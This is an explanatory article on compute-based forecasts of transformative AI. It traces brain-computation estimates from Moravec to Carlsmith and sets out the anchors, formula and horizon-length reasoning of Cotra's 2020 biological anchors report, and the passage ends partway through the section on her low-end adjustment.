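# How much compute transformative AI might need: past estimates, how they shifted, and what they implied for arrival dates

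## What does it mean to say that transformative AI needs a certain amount of compute?

Compute-based forecasting is a method for estimating when very capable artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive. Compute is the amount of calculation that a computer performs. The forecaster estimates how much compute a developer would need to build such a system, projects how much a developer could afford in each future year, and looks for the first year in which that would be enough. Researchers have made such forecasts since the 1980s. The best known is in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

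In a typical forecast, transformative AI needs between 1e27 and 1e33 FLOP. To understand this claim, a reader has to know what the unit is, which computation it counts, what kind of system would qualify as transformative, how likely each part of the range is, and which year's algorithms the forecaster assumed.

### Operations, and operations per second

Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence training computation* (2025) defines one FLOP, or floating-point operation, as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. The totals are so large that forecasters write them in powers of ten. For example, 3e23 is a 3 followed by 23 zeros. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so the range from 1e27 to 1e33 FLOP covers six OOM, or a factor of a million.

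FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second. FLOP measures the total number of operations in a training run, which is speed multiplied by time. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 100 days and each chip sustains 4e14 FLOP/s. Together the chips perform 4e19 FLOP/s, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run uses about 3.5e26 FLOP.

The same arithmetic works for brains, if a brain's activity has an equivalent in FLOP/s at all. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra gave a central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the human brain. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at that rate a brain performs roughly 1e24 FLOP by adulthood. Many authors write "FLOPs" for both the rate and the total, so it is important to check the unit, since the two numbers here differ by nine OOM.

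### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the developer feeds the network examples, compares its guesses with the right answers, and adjusts the parameters to improve later guesses. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's method for lay readers, describes training as trial and error on a massive scale and notes that a bigger model and a harder task each raise the cost.

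Training compute is the total number of FLOP that this process takes. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counts only the FLOP needed to train the final version of a system, excluding small experiments and abandoned runs. Epoch AI gives two ways to estimate this number. One multiplies hardware by time, as in the example above. The other uses the model's architecture and the amount of training data.

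For transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, the second method reduces to a short formula, which *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives. When the model processes one token (a word or a piece of one), each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, the calculation of how to adjust each parameter, and that costs another 4. Hence:

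training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 3.15e23 FLOP for its training. Running the finished model takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 3.5e11 FLOP per token. The compute used to train GPT-3 would therefore be enough to run it on about 900 billion tokens.

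Forecasts of transformative AI now focus on the compute needed for training. Cotra told Filan that earlier forecasters in the tradition of Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil asked when a computer powerful enough to run a human brain would become cheap. She thought their dates were too early because they underestimated how hard it would be to find the right program once the computer existed. In her framework, training is the search for that program and accounts for most of the cost.

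For scale, training AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing StarCraft II, took about 1e23 FLOP according to Cotra, and GPT-3 took about 3e23. Epoch AI puts PaLM, Google's 2022 language model, at about 2.5e24. Published outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at about 2e25 and xAI's Grok 4 (2025) at about 5e26, but these are less certain because neither developer has released a count. By these figures, Grok 4 took about 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier, a little over three OOM more. AI legislation also uses figures such as 1e25 or 1e26 FLOP, but as thresholds that determine which models carry extra duties, not as estimates of what transformative AI needs.

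### What would count as transformative

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky gave an early definition of transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also cites a looser definition by Allan Dafoe, which requires only radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. The paper objects that Karnofsky's comparison is imprecise, because it is far from obvious what it would take for an advance in AI to bring about change on that scale.

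Cotra made the idea measurable by tying it to economic growth. She told Filan that AI is transformative if it makes growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles about every two and a half years instead of the current 25 or so.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the usage Cotra describes, means a program that matches human performance at every task people can perform. She calls transformative AI a slightly broader notion. A collection of specialised systems might transform the economy without any of them being general, and a general system might exist for some time before it changes much, because firms have yet to put it to work. Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that a "competent" AGI would probably be enough for transformative AI. Definitions of AGI also vary between forecasters, so a date for AGI and a date for transformative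 AI can differ even when the forecasters agree about the technology.

To estimate how many FLOP are needed, a forecaster needs a more concrete target than either definition provides. Cotra uses a "transformative model", a single trained model that would have the required effect if many copies of it were at work. She reasons from a virtual human, a system that can do what a remote worker does about as well and as cheaply. She thinks this would be enough, but that a transformative model could have gaps in its abilities and be somewhat less capable overall. Karnofsky prefers a different target, AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

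The choice of definition may affect the compute estimate less than one would expect. In a 2022 summary of Cotra's report, Epoch AI suspects that she would have used the same biological comparisons under a somewhat different definition. If so, the estimate depends much more on the comparison with the brain than on the threshold for economic growth, and it is not a measure of the compute needed for exactly tenfold growth.

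### Why the requirement is a probability distribution

A compute requirement is the least training compute that would produce transformative AI with the algorithms of a given year. Such a number presumably exists, but nobody knows it, and forecasters disagree about it by many orders of magnitude. Cotra told Filan that her own estimate spans about 22 orders of magnitude. A single figure would hide this uncertainty, so forecasters give a probability distribution, which shows how likely they think each possible value is.

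A forecaster might be sure that the requirement lies between 1e27 and 1e33 FLOP but see no reason to favour any part of that range. The natural choice is then a log-uniform distribution, which gives each of the six orders of magnitude a probability of one sixth. The median, which the requirement is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, is 1e30 FLOP, the midpoint in powers of ten. The 50% interval runs from the 25th percentile to the 75th, or from about 3e28 to about 3e31 FLOP. It spans three orders of magnitude, a factor of a thousand.

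The ordinary average of the same distribution would be misleading. It is about 7e31 FLOP, above the top of the 50% interval, because the few largest values dominate it. Medians and percentiles do not have this problem.

Real forecasts seldom have such a simple shape. Cotra's is a weighted mixture of several hypotheses about how much compute is needed, with 10% of the probability reserved for the possibility that the requirement is higher than any of them implies. A reader who sees only the endpoints of a published range should therefore check how much probability the author placed outside it.

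### Algorithm years and effective compute

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, so a compute requirement goes out of date. It means little without its algorithm year, the year whose algorithms it assumes. Cotra conditioned her distribution on 2020 algorithms and noted that the distributions for later years would shift towards smaller amounts of compute.

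To convert a requirement from one algorithm year to another, divide by the gain in efficiency between them:

requirement with year-B algorithms = requirement with year-A algorithms ÷ efficiency gain from A to B

Consider 3e34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which Epoch AI gives as the centre of one of Cotra's hypotheses. What it becomes by 2026 depends almost entirely on the rate of progress:

| Assumed rate of progress | Gain over six years | 3e34 FLOP becomes |
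| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency doubles every 2.5 years | about 5 | about 6e33 |
| Efficiency doubles every 16 months | about 23 | about 1e33 |
| Efficiency triples every year | 729 | about 4e31 |

The slowest rate is the middle of Cotra's assumed range, a doubling every two to three years. *Transformative AI and Compute* reports that the 16-month figure comes from Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers work directly on reducing the compute that ImageNet models need, but nobody can yet do the same for a transformative model. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 140, or just over two OOM, though both start from the same estimate.

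The conversion divides every percentile by the same number, so on a logarithmic scale the whole distribution shifts down and keeps its width. If the forecaster is also unsure of the efficiency gain, as anyone should be, the converted distribution is wider than the original. The rule also can't apply indefinitely. Cotra capped total algorithmic progress at between one and five orders of magnitude, depending on the hypothesis, and tripling every year for six years already amounts to nearly three.

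A forecaster can also account for better algorithms by adjusting the supply of compute and leaving the requirement fixed. The adjusted supply is called effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a base year. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes it as depending on how much better a FLOP is now than a FLOP was in 2020. Grok 4's estimated 5e26 physical FLOP becomes about 1.2e29 effective FLOP on a 2020 base if efficiency tripled in each of the five years to 2025, but only 2e27 if it doubled every two and a half years. Adjusting the supply gives the same answer as adjusting the requirement, but a forecaster who does both counts the same progress twice.

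### The three parts of a forecast

Every compute-based forecast has the same skeleton. First comes the compute needed, a distribution with an algorithm year. Then comes the compute available: the money a developer will spend on one training run, multiplied by the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. Progress in algorithms enters on one side or the other. The third part is the date when the two meet. In symbols, if R is the requirement with the algorithms of year Y and C is the physical compute that a developer can afford in that year, then

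probability that the compute is affordable by year Y = probability that R ≤ C

Under the log-uniform distribution from 1e27 to 1e33, a developer with access to 1e28 FLOP has a one-in-six chance of having enough for transformative AI. Each additional order of magnitude adds another sixth, so the chance is one half at 1e30. The growth rate of available compute then determines when each probability is reached.

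The same comparison can be made in dollars. In 2021, Karnofsky estimated that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the longest tasks would cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. He also expected that AI companies would eventually be able to spend a trillion dollars or more on large models. Even with a trillion-dollar budget, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would still have to cut the cost about a million-fold.

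The calculation gives a date when the required compute becomes affordable, which Cotra uses as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. She told Filan that transformative AI might come sooner if several specialised models, perhaps with some hand-written programming, could do the job before anyone could afford the single large one. She also said it might come later if developers had the compute but lacked the data or training environments to use it.

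## How were compute estimates made before 2020?

Early forecasters estimated how fast the human brain computes and asked when a computer of that speed would be affordable. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began making such estimates in the 1970s and revised them into the late 1990s.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec first estimated about 1e12 operations per second in 1974, by comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that people thought the estimate horribly pessimistic. AI researchers' computers then ran at about 1e6 operations per second, and his adviser John McCarthy thought existing machines were already fast enough for human-level AI.

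For his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. This was a firmer starting point because scientists knew roughly what the retina does, and robot-vision programs did something similar. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) sets out the calculation. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying a signal about edges or motion in one patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images per second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect each edge or motion, so matching the retina takes 1e6 × 10 × 100 = 1e9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 1e14 instructions per second.

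*Mind Children* had scaled up by the number of neurons and arrived at 1e13. Moravec later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised his estimate tenfold. He also counted computer instructions, which are not quite the same as FLOP. Grace (2015) used an empirical conversion between the two and got about 3e13 FLOP/s.

Moravec checked his figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3e12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, since nobody had measured that fraction and a tenth or a thousandth might have seemed just as plausible.

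Moravec extrapolated the falling cost of computation to get a date. He expected supercomputers to pass 1e14 within a decade, but he doubted that anyone would dedicate a $20 million machine to imitating one person. He therefore focused on when the same speed would cost about $1,000, which he expected before 2030.

### Counting synapses

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's 1e14 as a lower bound and worked out an upper bound from anatomy:

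1e11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal ≈ 1e17 operations per second

The upper bound of 1e17 operations per second (2.5e17 before rounding) assumes that every signal matters. The lower bound of 1e14 assumes that programmers can replace groups of a thousand neurons with something that needs much less computation. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 managed 1.5e12 operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach 1e14 between 2004 and 2008 and 1e17 between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might wait up to ten years longer for access. The thousandfold gap between the bounds therefore moved the date by only 10 to 15 years.

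In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that 1e16 operations per second would be enough to reproduce what the brain does, and that simulating all the nonlinear behaviour of every neuron would take 1e19. The Foresight Institute treats Kurzweil's numbers as a conservative baseline, because Moravec assumes that programmers can find more efficient ways to do much of what the brain does.

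Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test, by conversing indistinguishably from a person, by 2029, and that the "singularity", a profound break in human capability, would come in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the reasoning behind the second date. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 1e17 operations per second and the world would spend $1e12 a year on computing, so each year's new machines would add at least 1e26 operations per second, Kurzweil's figure for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, each year's new machines would add a billion times as much. AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil gives no clear reason why the singularity should come at that point rather than when new machines first match all human brains, more than a decade earlier.

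### Carlsmith's 2020 estimate

Joseph Carlsmith revisited this question in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), with help from more than 30 experts. He was Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, and her forecast draws on his analysis. He asked what speed would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain performs, not what the minimum would be. Studying the brain can show that a certain speed is enough, but not whether a slower one would also work.

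His companion summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), explains four methods. He puts most weight on modelling the signals between cells. The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and he thinks a typical neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, so about 1e13 to 1e15 signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per signal gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He thinks this range plausibly also covers learning, meaning the changes that experience makes to synapses and neurons. Bostrom's upper bound is close to the top of this range partly by luck, because he assumed a firing rate at least a hundred times higher than Carlsmith's but allowed only a twentieth of Carlsmith's maximum FLOP per signal.

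The second method, which Moravec used, is to scale up from a part of the brain that computers can imitate. Carlsmith points out that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. For example, it anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need around 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. Scaling those up gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith gives this estimate little weight, since the networks may use far more operations than the task requires. A similar calculation with image classifiers and the visual cortex gives 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s, but it depends on inputs that he calls "very made-up".

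The third method starts from the brain's power supply of about 20 watts and the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit. An ideal computer using that much power could perform at most about 7e21 ordinary FLOP/s. This isn't a strict ceiling for the brain, because its operations need not erase bits as a computer's do. The fourth method, which he covers only briefly, compares how fast brains and computers move information.

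Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 1e21. His central estimate is only ten times Moravec's. However, he is not a neuroscientist, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low figures.

### The dates that have passed

The hardware forecasts did well. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6e14 operations per second by 2005, within the period Bostrom had predicted for the lower bound. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku reached about 4e17 FLOP/s in 2020, passing the upper bound within the period he had predicted for it. By then, a single V100 chip costing about $10,000 could perform up to 1e14 FLOP/s, ten years before Moravec's predicted date for home computers.

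Human-level AI did not follow, although Bostrom had guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns to supply the software. But he never presented his hardware dates as firm dates for AI, and in 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

Moravec's first dates failed for another reason. In 1974 he thought an Apollo-scale effort costing a few billion dollars could build a brain-speed machine in about ten years. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* also gave ten years for closing the gap. Nobody funded such a project. From 1960 to 1990 AI researchers moved to ever cheaper machines, and the speed available to them stayed near 1e6 instructions per second.

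Moravec's forecast thus slipped from about 1984 to about 2030, mostly because he assumed a much lower price for the machine. In his 1974 chart, the cost of transistors fell a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, raising the brain estimate from 1e12 to 1e14 adds one decade, and waiting for the machine's price to fall from a few billion dollars to $1,000 adds more than three.

The failed forecasts count against the idea that human-level AI arrives soon after computers become as fast as a brain. They are weak evidence on whether 1e14 or 1e17 was the right estimate of the brain's speed, because a fast enough computer without a suitable program would also have failed to produce human-level AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the whole tradition, goes further and argues that biological figures were never a guide to dates. Moravec's forecast date of 2030 and Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 are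 still in the future.

### From a speed to a training total

The early forecasts left out the compute needed for training. Carlsmith notes that Moravec and Kurzweil both knew software could be hard to create and offered separate arguments that it would be developed. Training can take far more compute than running the trained model. ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture, but training it took about 1e19, a billion times as much.

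Moravec and Bostrom both came close to this point. Bostrom observed that the time needed to train a neural network rises steeply with its size. Moravec imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would process large training sets and copy the results into every robot. He did not calculate the total compute this training would take. If the robot's computer runs at 1e14 operations per second and the factory supercomputer trains for one year, the total is about 3e24 operations.

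A more direct method is to count the computation a brain performs in its first billion seconds. At 1e15 FLOP/s, that is the 1e24 FLOP calculated earlier. If two estimates of the brain's speed differ by some factor, their totals differ by the same factor. The table counts each operation in the early estimates as one FLOP.

| Estimate of the brain | Speed per second | Total over 1e9 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
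| Moravec, 1998 | 1e14 | 1e23 |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 1e15 | 1e24 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 1e16 | 1e25 |
| Bostrom, upper bound | 1e17 | 1e26 |
| Carlsmith, signalling method | 1e13 to 1e17 | 1e22 to 1e26 |

These totals equal the compute needed to train an AI only if the AI learns as much from each operation as a child does. Existing systems don't appear to. GPT-4 was trained with an estimated 2e25 FLOP, twenty times the central figure, and did not transform the economy. A child also starts with a brain whose structure evolution has already shaped, and a developer may need extra compute to find a comparable structure. The 2020 biological anchors report therefore included both a lifetime's computation and evolution's among its starting points.

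### The compute that evolution used

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much compute it would take to repeat evolution's search on a computer. They counted neurons because they reasoned that an artificial version of natural selection would have to simulate brains to test them. The world holds about 1e19 insects. They assumed that each has 1e5 neurons, as a fruit fly does, for a total of 1e24, and multiplied by ten to include all other animals. They then supposed that a computer simulates these 1e25 neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year.

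The estimate depends on how detailed each simulated neuron must be. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, and a realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million. More detailed models can take three or four orders of magnitude more than that, while models that treat groups of neurons together can take two or three orders of magnitude less than the simple one. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s for the whole simulation, or 3e38 to 3e51 FLOP over a year (about 3e7 seconds). Their printed inputs seem to give about 1e34 FLOP/s at the low end, which would raise the smallest total to 3e41 FLOP. Either way, the fastest supercomputer of the time, at 1e16 FLOP/s, was far too slow, and they judged that even a century of Moore's law would not be enough.

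Shulman and Bostrom regarded the figure as an upper bound. Much of natural selection acts on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. An engineer could avoid that waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The estimate therefore rules out very little below its upper end.

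Estimates based on evolution are also subject to a selection effect. Every intelligent species will find that evolution produced it, even if intelligence arises on only one planet in 10^1000, so evolution's success on Earth is doubtful evidence that one planet's worth of evolution is normally enough. If it usually takes a million planets, a developer who repeats Earth's history once will probably fail, and the expected compute rises by a factor of a million.

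How serious this problem is depends on how observers should reason from their own existence, which is unsettled. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all observers. All observers have evolved, so people can't infer from having evolved whether observers evolve easily. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. That overwhelmingly favours the hypothesis that observers evolve easily, but some philosophers object that it does so almost regardless of the biological evidence.

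Under self-sampling, animals outside the human line still provide evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use independently, as did crows and elephants. No selection effect guarantees that observers will see such cases, so they suggest that much of the path from simple nervous systems to clever animals was not a fluke. They cannot settle whether the same is true of nervous systems themselves, which evolved only once on Earth, or of the final step to human intelligence.

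## How did the 2020 biological anchors report reach its range?

Cotra circulated her report as a four-part draft in July 2020 and derived the compute requirement in the third part. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so she estimated the requirement from six comparisons with biology, which she calls anchors. She turned each comparison into a probability distribution over the training compute needed with 2020 algorithms, then weighted the six distributions by how plausible she found them.

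Two of the anchors are the total computation done in one human lifetime and over evolution. For the other four, Cotra chose a model size and estimated how much training data a model that size would need.

### The formula and its inputs

The four estimates that start from a model's size share one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

- F is the number of FLOP that the model performs per subjective second.
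- H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one data point.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K·P^α is the number of data points that a model with P parameters needs. K and α are constants that describe how data requirements grow with model size.

A subjective second is the time in which a model takes in as much as a person does in one second. People read three or four words per second. In an example that Epoch AI repeats from the report, a model uses 1,000 times as many FLOP/s as the brain but reads 3,000 to 4,000 words per second, so it performs about as many FLOP per subjective second as a person does. The speed at which a developer runs the model therefore doesn't affect F.

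Cotra sets F at 1e16 FLOP/s, ten times her central figure of 1e15 for the brain. She told Filan that a transformative model could have gaps in its abilities, which might save one order of magnitude, but that human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than natural ones. For example, eyes resolve more detail than cameras and are smaller and cheaper to make, while solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but cost far more to manufacture. The net factor of ten is a judgement. As a rough check, F implies that the models of 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which Cotra thought was not obviously inconsistent with what they could do.

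Cotra derives P, the number of parameters, from F, the FLOP per second the model uses. An ordinary neural network performs between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input. To work at human speed, a model would have to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second, since synapses fire roughly 0.1 to 2 times per second, people speak about 2.5 words per second, and they react in about a quarter of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with an F of 1e16 would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Cotra centres her distribution on 3e14, a little below the middle of that range, because models with fewer parameters need less data, which gives developers a reason to keep the number down. Her figure is about 1,700 times GPT-3's parameter count and slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

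The exponent α determines how quickly the need for data grows with model size. Theoretical results suggest that a model ten times as large needs ten times as much data, so α would be 1. Measurements on language models had given 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the method, and a study of a wider set of tasks had given 1.39. The report's central value is 0.8, so a model ten times as large needs about 6.3 times as many data points.

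### One anchor, step by step

The medium-horizon anchor has a typical horizon of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. Cotra uses a K of 1,700 in one of her examples. With that value and her central inputs, the calculation has three steps:

1. Data points: (3e14)^0.8 is about 3.8e11, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5e14, or about two data points per parameter.
2. Experience: 6.5e14 data points of 32,000 seconds each make about 2e19 subjective seconds, or some 650 billion years.
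3. Compute: 2e19 seconds at 1e16 FLOP each come to about 2e35 FLOP.

The report's median for this anchor is 3e34, about a seventh of that. The same arithmetic gives 2e32 for the short-horizon anchor, compared with the report's 1e31, and 2e38 for the long-horizon anchor, compared with its 1e38. The figures probably differ because she combined whole distributions. When distributions are lopsided or depend on one another, the median of their product differs from the product of their central values. Other sources may list slightly different medians. Epoch AI, for example, gives 1e32 for short horizons and 1e37 for long ones.

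An error in the brain estimate becomes almost twice as large in the training requirement, measured in orders of magnitude. If F is ten times larger, P is too, and the model needs 6.3 times as many data points, so training takes 63 times as much compute. Carlsmith's signalling method gave a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for the brain. Those four orders of magnitude become about seven in the training requirement, before adding any uncertainty about the horizon. Cotra told Filan that the brain's speed was the most important number to get right, because every anchor depends on it in some way, and that horizon length came second.

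### How long is a data point?

Horizon length (H) is how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model's guess at the next word can be checked immediately. A StarCraft player learns the result after a game of about ten minutes, and a student may work on a problem for an hour before checking the answer. In evolution, one data point is an animal's whole life, and the result is whether it had offspring. Training compute is proportional to H, so a model that needs year-long data points takes about 30 million times as much compute to train as an otherwise identical model that needs one-second data points.

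Cotra didn't want to assume that a transformative model would have the same horizon as current models, because horizons seemed to grow as tasks became more interesting. She told Filan that systems for playing Atari games in 2015 looked about seven seconds ahead, while the StarCraft and Dota systems of 2020 looked five to ten minutes ahead.

The case for short horizons is that a lot of valuable work comes in small, repetitive pieces. A developer could train a language model on internet text, adjust it on transcripts of customer service calls, and improve it further with ratings from customers. The model would get feedback within a word or two on most of what it has to learn, such as writing sensible English. Cotra thought models of this kind could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of human labour, by economic value. She listed customer service, routine programming, research assistance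 and some factory work.

The case for long horizons is that a transformative model would have to learn new things quickly, and existing training methods are slow. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, but AlphaStar went through 400,000 subjective years of play. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the parameters by the same simple rule after each batch of examples, and decades of use have not greatly reduced the amount of data it needs. A model that takes over large parts of the economy, or of scientific research, will keep encountering problems that its training data did not cover. Cotra therefore expected that developers would need meta-learning, in which a slow training method finds a model that can itself learn faster.

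Natural selection produced fast learners in this way, over hundreds of millions of generations that each lasted months or years. It might also take months or years of experience to tell which of two similar models learns better, in which case the horizon would be that long.

Meta-learning had achieved little by 2020, which might seem to count against this idea. Cotra replied with a calculation for a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model between the size of a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and about 3e9 parameters:

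3,600 × 1e11 × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 2e25 FLOP

At 2020 prices this would have cost about $200 million, far more than such a model was worth, so the lack of impressive results was no surprise. The calculation shows only that the idea had not had a fair test. It is not evidence that meta-learning would work at that scale.

Cotra also saw several ways in which developers might shorten a long horizon:

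- People can often judge an action long before its consequences arrive. Adults reward a child for brushing its teeth without waiting for the dentist's verdict, and a human overseer could reward a model in the same way.
- A long decision may consist of many short steps of reasoning. A model could learn the steps, chain them together, and then learn to imitate the result. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, learned in a similar way.
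- Some short skills extend to longer problems. A model that has truly learned the rules of arithmetic can add numbers of any length.
- The long-term part of a task may be simple or unimportant. A game of Dota takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system beat human players with a horizon of about two minutes, because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

She thought these methods would take years to develop and were more likely to bring horizons down to minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She noted that a more accurate model would shift probability towards shorter horizons over time. Her model kept the weights fixed, so its later dates are somewhat too late if she was right about this.

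Any real training run will mix skills with different horizons, and the average horizon is very sensitive to the mixture. In one model Cotra considered, a fixed share of the data goes to one-second skills, the same share of the remainder goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80%, but 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, if it is 20%. She had no evidence for any particular share, and she reports that different intuitions about such mixtures were an important reason the people she talked to disagreed about dates.

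Cotra divided the horizons into three bands, each spanning three orders of magnitude, and treated each band as a separate anchor. The short band runs from one second to 1,000 seconds, the medium band from 1,000 to a million seconds (about 12 days), and the long band from a million to a billion seconds (about 32 years). She calls these boundaries somewhat arbitrary. The distribution within each band is log-uniform. The short, medium and long bands have typical horizons of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and about one year, and median requirements of 1e31, 3e34 and 1e38 FLOP.

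### The genome anchor

The fourth anchor that uses the formula has the same F but far fewer parameters. Evolution searched among small genomes that code for large brains, rather than among all possible large brains, and perhaps human researchers can do the same. Cotra therefore sets P at 7.5e8, because the human genome holds about 750 million bytes of information. She uses a horizon of one to 32 years because the search resembles evolution's. The median is 3e33 FLOP, which is between the medians of the short- and medium-horizon anchors because the small number of parameters outweighs the very long horizon.

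She doubted that anyone could build such a model soon. It would perform millions of operations per parameter, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks. If that were easy, developers would already be doing it to save compute. The video game example also counts against the idea. Mice have genomes of about the same size as humans, so a mouse-like learner would need about 7.5e8 data points of one hour each. At 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, training it would take 2.7e23 FLOP, which would have cost a few million dollars in 2020. Researchers could easily have afforded that, but they had tried to build models that learn complex new skills and had not succeeded.

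Cotra found a looser reading more plausible, in which developers still train an ordinary large network and the genome only indicates how much of the training has to involve long horizons. Evolution had to find at most 750 million bytes of information through year-long trials, so a model might need long trials for only a similarly small part of what it learns.

### The lifetime and evolution anchors

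Cotra multiplied the lifetime total of 1e24 FLOP by 1,000, a factor she calls somewhat arbitrary, and got a median of 1e27. She increased the total because existing models need far more experience than children do. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar played StarCraft for about 10,000 lifetimes. Children also have a head start from evolution. In addition, Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers, found that human technologies typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts. The distribution around the median is very wide, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a long tail towards higher values.

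Cotra saw two ways this anchor could be right, though both seemed unlikely to her. A transformative model might be thousands of times smaller than she expected and learn from data points a few seconds long, or developers might find a way to train a large model on far less data than past trends imply.

Cotra estimated the computation done over the course of evolution by multiplying the time since the first neurons by the computation going on in nervous systems at any one moment. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 1e16 seconds. The average ancestor was probably tiny, so she used the nematode, a small worm, as a stand-in. About 1e21 nematodes performing 1e4 FLOP/s each come to 1e25 FLOP/s, which over 1e16 seconds gives 1e41 FLOP. This is towards the lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's earlier range for simulating evolution, 3e38 to 3e51 FLOP.

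Like Shulman and Bostrom, Cotra expected that engineers could avoid much of natural selection's waste. She still left the median at 1e41, which she admits was a "fudge" to make up for evolutionary computation she might have undercounted, such as the work of simulating the DNA of very simple animals, but she gave the distribution a long tail towards lower values.

### The cut at the low end

Some of these distributions, especially the lifetime one, implied a real chance that a developer could already have trained a transformative model in 2020. Cotra considered this unlikely because no company had done it. The AlphaStar run of about 1e23 FLOP had cost around $1 million, and many companies could have spent far more if they had expected a large profit.

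She therefore reduced the probability of low requirements in every distribution. Below 1e23 FLOP she set it to zero. Above 1e27 FLOP she left it unchanged. In between, the share that she kept rises steadily with each order of magnitude:

share kept at x FLOP = (log10(x) − 23) ÷ 4

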